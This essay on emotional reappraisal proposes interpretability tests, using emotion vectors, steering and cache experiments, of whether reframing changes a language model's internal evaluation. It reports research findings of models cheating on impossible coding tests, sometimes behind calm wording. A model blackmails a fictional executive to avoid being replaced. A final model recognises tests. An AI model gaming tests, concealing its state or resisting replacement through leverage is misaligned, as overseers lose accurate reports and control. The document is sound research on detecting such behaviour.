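Reappraisal can also fail when a person doesn't believe the new interpretation. Maya might tell herself that the architecture firm had already chosen its temporary worker but still think that she failed the interview.

Wood, Perunovic and Lee (2009) found that repeating positive statements about oneself can backfire. In one experiment, people wrote down their thoughts for four minutes, and some had to repeat "I'm a lovable person" each time they heard a bell. Among people with low self-esteem, those who repeated the sentence felt worse afterward than those who didn't. The researchers suggested that a claim far from what people believe about themselves reminds them of the evidence against it. But Flynn and Bordieri (2020) failed to replicate the result. Reframing a particular event also differs from repeating a fixed sentence about oneself, because people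 can usually adjust the reframe until it seems credible.

If plausibility matters a great deal, people should choose reappraisal more often when a situation is easy to reinterpret. In the five studies that Matthews and colleagues combined, the average correlation between ease of reinterpretation and choosing reappraisal was only 0.10, and the confidence interval (−0.03 to 0.23) included zero. In one of those studies, by Sheppes and colleagues in 2014, the correlation was 0.32. These results concern whether people choose to reappraise, and an implausible reframe could still fail after they have chosen it.

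Lazarus's soundtracks suggest that a false reframe can work when people have no reason to doubt it, as with the students who heard that the boys felt no pain. Nobody has established how much people need to believe a reframe for it to work. A direct test would randomly assign people to reframes of the same event that are equally positive but differ in plausibility, then measure belief and feeling both immediately and after a reminder. The effect of not believing a reframe might only become clear at the reminder, such as when Maya walks past the firm and has to convince herself again.

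### A flaw in the strategy or a poor match?

Researchers increasingly attribute these harms to a poor match between strategy and situation, which seems right for the later examples. When Hannah stops minding the noise, or a voter stops being angry, reappraisal has worked as intended. The mistake was to use it on an emotion that was a response to something they could change.

The difficulty of starting reappraisal late or using it on an intense event is different, because it comes from how reappraisal works. A person can avoid this difficulty by switching to distraction, but may then have to return to the event later.

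Some evidence suggests that people benefit from switching strategies at the right time. Birk and Bonanno (2016) let participants switch partway through viewing a picture. In their first study, where people began with reappraisal and could change to distraction, those who switched had been frowning more and reported stronger negative feelings. Frequent switching was associated with higher life satisfaction in people whose switches closely followed their brow activity, and with lower satisfaction in people whose switches did not. None of these associations appeared in the second study, where people began with distraction and could change to reappraisal. Matching switches to emotional responses may therefore matter mainly for deciding when to abandon a reframe.

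Matching is also hard in practice because people have to judge how controllable a situation is while they are upset about it. That judgement is itself an appraisal, so reframing can change it. If Hannah calms herself by deciding that neighbours are always noisy and nothing can be done, a problem she could probably solve will seem to call for reframing instead.

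## Which signs of human reappraisal could test reframing in AI systems?

Suppose a programmer asks a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to write a function that must pass four automatic tests. One test requires a speed that no solution can reach without cheating. After three failures, the model's messages become frantic. The programmer then writes, "The client set these tests to find out where the limits are, so they learn as much from a failure as from a pass," and the model's next message is calm.

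The reframe may have changed how the model evaluates a failed test, or only how it words its replies. Language models learn to continue a text in a way that fits what came before, and a calm reply fits a calm remark. If only the wording has changed, the model may be as likely as before to cheat on the test, and its messages will give less warning.

Researchers have no accepted way to tell these possibilities apart. The criteria proposed here are inferences from the human evidence, and nobody has validated them on AI systems. A model's "evaluation" here means internal processing that represents how a situation bears on the model's task and influences what the model does next. The word doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

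### Why a questionnaire is not enough

The easiest method is to ask the model how it feels. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025), Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues gave GPT-4 an anxiety questionnaire. Its reported anxiety rose after it read accounts of traumatic events. Mindfulness exercises then lowered it, though not to the starting level.

This looks like a person calming down, but a model may give calmer questionnaire answers because they fit the relaxation exercise it has just read. Demand effects pose a similar problem in the picture task, but there researchers could check people's ratings against their brow muscle activity. Ben-Zion and colleagues cite earlier research in which distressing prompts also changed models' behaviour and amplified their biases, so the texts may affect more than the answers, though the questionnaire alone can't show whether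 they do.

### Emotion vectors

Researchers can now look for emotion concepts inside a language model. The model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called activations. The small model in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026), for example, uses 1,152 numbers per token. An emotion vector is a direction in these activations that corresponds to an emotion concept.

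In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for 171 emotions from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics. A character had to feel the emotion, but the story could not use the emotion word or its synonyms. They fed the stories back through the model and recorded its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. Finally, they removed patterns that accounted for much of the variation in activations on emotionally neutral dialogues.

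Suppose, for illustration, that a model had only two numbers per token. If they average (5, 1) in stories about fear and (2, 5) across all emotions, the difference is (3, −4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, −0.8). A new passage with activations of (4, 1) then has a fear score of

0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.6

A passage with activations of (2, 3) scores −1.2, so the concept of fear is less active there.

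Researchers can also test whether a vector affects what the model does by adding it to the activations while the model is running, which is called steering. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. The model tended to prefer activities that activated the "blissful" vector (a correlation of 0.71) and to reject those that activated the "hostile" vector (−0.74).

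Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, that would raise its win rate against an equally rated activity from 50 to about 77 per cent. Steering with the "hostile" vector lowered the score by 303 points, which would reduce that win rate from 50 to about 15 per cent.

Part of this effect may come from the model losing track of the activity rather than evaluating it differently. The researchers used vectors half as large as the model's typical activations. At that strength, when they asked the model to describe defrauding elderly people, it wrote about spreading happiness and no longer mentioned fraud.

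Steering at a fifth of the earlier strength changed how often the model cheated on impossible programming tasks like the one in the opening example. Across seven tasks, it cheated about 5 per cent of the time when the researchers subtracted the "desperate" vector and about 70 per cent when they added it. In one example with the vector added, the model cheated but its messages showed no sign of emotion. Calm wording is therefore poor evidence that the vector is inactive or that the model will behave well.

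### Do the vectors measure what their names suggest?

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether an emotion vector responds only to emotional words. They gave the model a message from a user who felt "really great" after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and wanted more. Only the dose varied, at either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the dangerous dose, even though the words were cheerful. The later layers also distinguished between people who said they felt an emotion and people who said they didn't, while the early layers responded to the emotion word in both cases.

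Other models have similar structures. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) found that three open models arrange emotions roughly by how pleasant and how intense they are, as psychologists do. The arrangement is slightly curved, so a straight direction only approximates it, though usually well.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) repeated the extraction with a Gemma model. All 171 vectors were more active on their own stories than on ordinary text, by at least one standard deviation. This is a weak test because the vectors came from those stories. The vectors were also active on emotional passages in other documents, but the token with the highest activation was often not the one that carried the emotion. Vectors for general distress stood out only weakly from ordinary text and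 tended to peak in the same places. A test of reframing should therefore average over whole passages and compare several vectors, since lower activation of the "desperate" vector could reflect a fall in any kind of distress.

A vector can also carry information that the model hardly uses. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026) studied two small Qwen models that classified tweets as positive or negative. Scores on eight emotion vectors alone predicted the right answer about 90 per cent of the time. Yet removing those directions from the activations lowered accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random directions of matched size. With sentences from film reviews, the extra loss was about 0.6 points and no longer statistically significant after correction. Khan and colleagues conclude that their results "do not establish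 a uniquely emotional mechanism". The vectors could matter more when a model chooses its own actions than when it labels other people's opinions, but every steering experiment needs the same comparison with random directions.

### No lasting state, but lasting traces

A person who gets bad news usually stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues found no such lasting state in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its emotion vectors mainly track the emotion relevant to the text it is reading or about to write. If the model writes a story about a frightened child, the "afraid" vector tracks the child's fear.

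The researchers also trained a separate classifier to detect a speaker's emotion even when the conversation was about something else. In dialogues where the speaker hid the emotion, it picked the right one of 15 about 76 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent by chance. But it responded weakly to ordinary documents, and most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the invented dialogues. The researchers can't rule out a lasting state that their methods miss.

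*The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* reports a similar gap in a small model, where emotion features were active during an "experience" but absent when the model recalled it.

Even so, a model can carry an effect forward without keeping a vector active. As it reads, it stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache, which it uses to produce later text. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) tested whether differences in the cache alone can change a choice.

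Researchers had a model write short passages about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They then fed the finished text back through the model and steered the model with a pleasant or unpleasant vector, but only during the passages about one zone. After switching off the steering, they asked which zone the model would continue in. The visible text was the same in every condition, so only the cache could change the model's choice.

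In five of the seven models tested, more pleasant steering made the model more likely to choose that zone, and more unpleasant steering made it less likely. Steering in random directions had much smaller effects. The preference reversed when the researchers asked which zone to avoid, so the steering had not just made one zone's name easier to produce.

The effect was about as large when the passages described visits by someone named Maya. The steering also changed the model's predictions about which zone a third person, who had never visited either zone, would choose. It seems to have given the zone a good or bad value rather than putting the model in a good or bad mood. An appraisal is also about a situation, so this result may be more relevant to reappraisal than a lasting mood would be.

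### Candidate tests

The table lists seven signs of human reappraisal, with the strength of the evidence for each and a possible test in a language model.

| Sign in people | Human evidence | Possible test in a model | Control needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The targeted appraisal shifts** | Moderate, mostly correlational | A reframe about blame changes the internal measure of responsibility more than that of importance | An equally positive reframe aimed at another appraisal |
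| **Reports agree with other measures** | Moderate for average changes, poor for differences between people | Reports and emotion vectors both change | Random directions; prompts that don't ask for calm |
| **The pattern differs from suppression** | Good for feelings, mixed for the body | Reframing changes how the model processes the situation, while hiding changes mainly the wording | An instruction to hide emotion that produces equally calm text |
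| **The effect persists** | Moderate for ratings, conflicting for the brain | The situation returns without the reframe | The same number of repetitions with no reframe |
| **Choices change** | Limited | The model cheats less | A reframe that doesn't recommend either choice |
| **Strong situations are harder to reframe** | Mixed | The reframe has a smaller proportional effect in severe situations | Equal time and text for every situation |
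| **Implausible reframes work less well** | Weak, with little direct testing | The effect shrinks when the context contradicts the reframe | Equally positive reframes that differ only in plausibility |

All seven tests compare the same model under different instructions, because the human evidence is much stronger for comparisons within a person.

The first test is probably the most informative, because general cheerfulness would not easily produce a specific shift in appraisal. If the programmer says that one of the tests is faulty, the model's responsibility for the failure should fall, but the task should remain as important as before. If the programmer says instead that this is a practice run, the importance should fall and the responsibility should stay the same. If these two equally pleasant statements both reduce responsibility and importance equally, the model is probably responding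 to their tone.

Some of the tools for this test exist. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues used 6,800 descriptions of emotional events that people had rated on 23 appraisals. They located several appraisals in the activations of a small Llama model and changed them one at a time. When they increased self-agency, the sense that the person caused the event, the emotion the model named shifted from sadness towards guilt, as appraisal theory predicts. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) separated two components of a complex emotion, superiority and relevance, and found that relevance gained weight relative to superiority in the later layers.

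But the Llama model was inferring how other people felt. A model could use appraisals correctly when it reads about someone else's failure and still not use them when its own code fails.

It is harder to test whether the effect of a reframe lasts in a model than in a person. A participant who sees a picture again a week later has only a memory of the reframe, but the exact words are available to a model for as long as they remain in the conversation. If the conversation ends and nothing is saved, the model has no trace of them, and neither case corresponds to a person who has changed their mind.

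Researchers could adapt Berg and Kaiser's method. The model would read the reframe, work on the task and then fail again. The researchers would then block access to the part of the cache that holds the reframe, but keep the parts that hold the later work. For comparison, they would run the same later text through the model without the reframe. Any difference between the two runs would show that the reframe had changed how the model processed the later text.

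A change in general pleasantness doesn't predict the result of the choice test well. In another experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues, an early version of the model could blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. Both the "happy" and the "sad" vector made blackmail less common, while the "desperate" vector raised it from 22 to 72 per cent. So researchers should decide in advance which vectors they expect to affect a given choice.

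The last two tests deserve the least weight because the human evidence behind them is so uncertain that a model could fail either one without clearly differing from people.

### Measures to leave out

Some well-known findings from human research would make bad tests, including those that depend on finding a counterpart of the amygdala or the prefrontal cortex in a model. Amygdala activity did not fall in the largest human samples. Tak and colleagues found that emotion processing is concentrated in the middle layers of several models, but a model could likewise reframe successfully without a fall in activity in those layers.

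General arousal is another poor choice, since reappraisal has little consistent effect on it in people. In a model, a soothing passage could also lower activity along the arousal dimension even if it reframed nothing.

Questionnaires about habitual reframing barely predict relief even in people. A model's answers also depend heavily on how its developers trained it to talk about itself, so further training could change those answers without changing how the model responds to failed tests.

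Researchers should also avoid ranking one system against another. Measures of how *well* individual people reappraise hardly agree with one another, and comparing models is harder still because each needs its own vectors and steering strength. Berg and Kaiser, for example, set each model's maximum strength at a level where the model still wrote coherent text. A larger effect in one model may only mean that the researchers could steer it more strongly.

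### An experiment with four conditions

Many of these tests fit into one experiment. Every run begins with the same impossible programming task and the same three failures. The researchers then add one of four passages of similar length:

- **Plain:** "The project files are in the usual folder, and the tests run automatically after each change."
- **Suppress:** "Keep your messages calm and professional, and don't show any frustration, whatever happens."
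- **Reframe:** "The client set these tests to find out where the limits are, so a failure tells them as much as a pass."
- **Cheerful:** "The garden behind the office is in full bloom, and the team had a lovely picnic there."

The model then receives an automatic message that the test has failed again. This message is identical in all four conditions, so the researchers can compare activations on the same words. They also record the model's reply and whether it cheats.

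Researchers should measure activations while the model reads the failure message as well as while it replies. Emotion vectors partly track the text the model is about to write, so an instruction to sound calm could lower activation of the "desperate" vector during the reply. A researcher who looked only at the reply might mistake suppression for reframing.

Sofroniew and colleagues found another way to tell the two apart, using "deflection" vectors extracted from dialogues in which a character felt one emotion and displayed another. When users insulted the model and it answered calmly, the "anger deflection" vector became active and the ordinary "angry" vector did not. The anger deflection vector stayed inactive when users described an injustice. Steering with deflection vectors had little effect on blackmail, so they seem to represent an emotion going unexpressed rather than a hidden emotion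 that drives behaviour.

If the reframe changes the model's evaluation, the results might look like this. The scores, from 0 to 10, and the percentages are invented.

| | Plain | Suppress | Reframe | Cheerful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Distress in the reply's wording** | 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| **"Desperate" vector while reading the failure message** | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| **"Desperate deflection" vector while replying** | 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
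| **Failure appraised as a threat to the task** | 8 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| **Runs in which the model cheats** | 30% | 30% | 12% | 28% |

The "desperate" vector falls by 3 points with the reframe and by 1 point with the cheerful passage, so the 2-point difference is a better estimate of what the reframe's meaning adds than the full 3-point drop. If the reframe changed only the wording of the reply, its column would look more like the suppression column, with a calm reply but unchanged appraisals and cheating. If pleasant words explained the whole effect, its column would look like the one for the cheerful passage.

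The deflection score is 3 even in the plain condition because Sofroniew's "desperate deflection" vector also activated on ordinary programming puzzles. Only the rise from 3 to 7 suggests that the model is leaving an emotion unexpressed.

The cheating result needs a further check, because if a failure is as useful to the client as a pass, the model has less reason to cheat, whatever happens to the "desperate" vector. The trader instruction that reduced people's loss aversion had the same problem. Researchers could hold the "desperate" vector at its level from the plain condition while the model reads the reframe and works on the task. If cheating then rose from 12 to 24 per cent, the vector would account for 12 of the 18 percentage points that the reframe had removed. Holding a random direction fixed in the same way should make little difference.

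This would be stronger evidence than most mediation analyses of people, in which researchers can't fix anyone's distress at a chosen level.

Researchers would need to test many situations and several versions of each reframe. Repeated runs of one programming task would show only how the model handles that task, much as repeated ratings of one photograph would show only how people respond to that photograph. Researchers would also need to check whether the model recognises the experiment as a test, because this could produce something like a demand effect in its choices as well as its reports. In the fictional blackmail scenario, the researchers used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the test too readily to blackmail anyone.

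### Objections to the tests

Positive words in the reframe could affect the vectors regardless of the reframe's meaning. The cheerful passage about a picnic measures part of this effect, but the model may largely ignore it because it is irrelevant to the task. A better control would use positive words that make failure *more* serious, such as "Everyone is thrilled about tonight's launch and can't wait to celebrate when this test passes." The "desperate" vector should fall if it follows the words and rise if it follows the meaning, as the "terrified" vector did with the cheerful message about an overdose. Researchers could also use gloomy words to make the failure matter less, for example by saying that the client has cancelled the whole miserable project.

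The objection that a model's measures aren't independent is harder to answer. A person's rating and brow activity can also share a bias, but they are separate responses. A model's report and its emotion vectors come from the same computation, which produces the next token. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, emotion activity just before a reply correlated at 0.87 with emotion activity during the reply. Some agreement between the vectors and the wording is therefore to be expected, and that agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between a person's face and their report.

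Disagreement between these signs is more informative. If a model replies calmly while its "desperate" vector is active, and then cheats, that suggests the reframing changed only its wording. This may become more common if developers train models to sound calm. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, warns that training a model to suppress emotional expression may teach it to mask its internal representations without removing them. The model's choices are also partly independent of its wording, especially when researchers hold the visible text fixed. But they still come from the same model, so no single result would settle whether reframing changed more than the wording.

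Passing every test would show only that reframing has a similar function in the model and in people, not that the model feels relief. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that the vectors apply equally to the assistant, the user and fictional characters, whereas people experience their own emotions from a single point of view. Human emotions also involve a body.

An experiment by Berg and Kaiser illustrates how little we can learn about experience from behaviour. They gave the model OLMo a tool that could remove steering, without telling it what the steering did. It used the tool on about 35 per cent of turns when the steering was strongly unpleasant, compared with about 7 per cent when the steering was in a random direction. On one of those turns, it also wrote that it had no personal experiences. Its training could have produced that denial whether or not it was true, and the model could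 have removed the steering without feeling anything.
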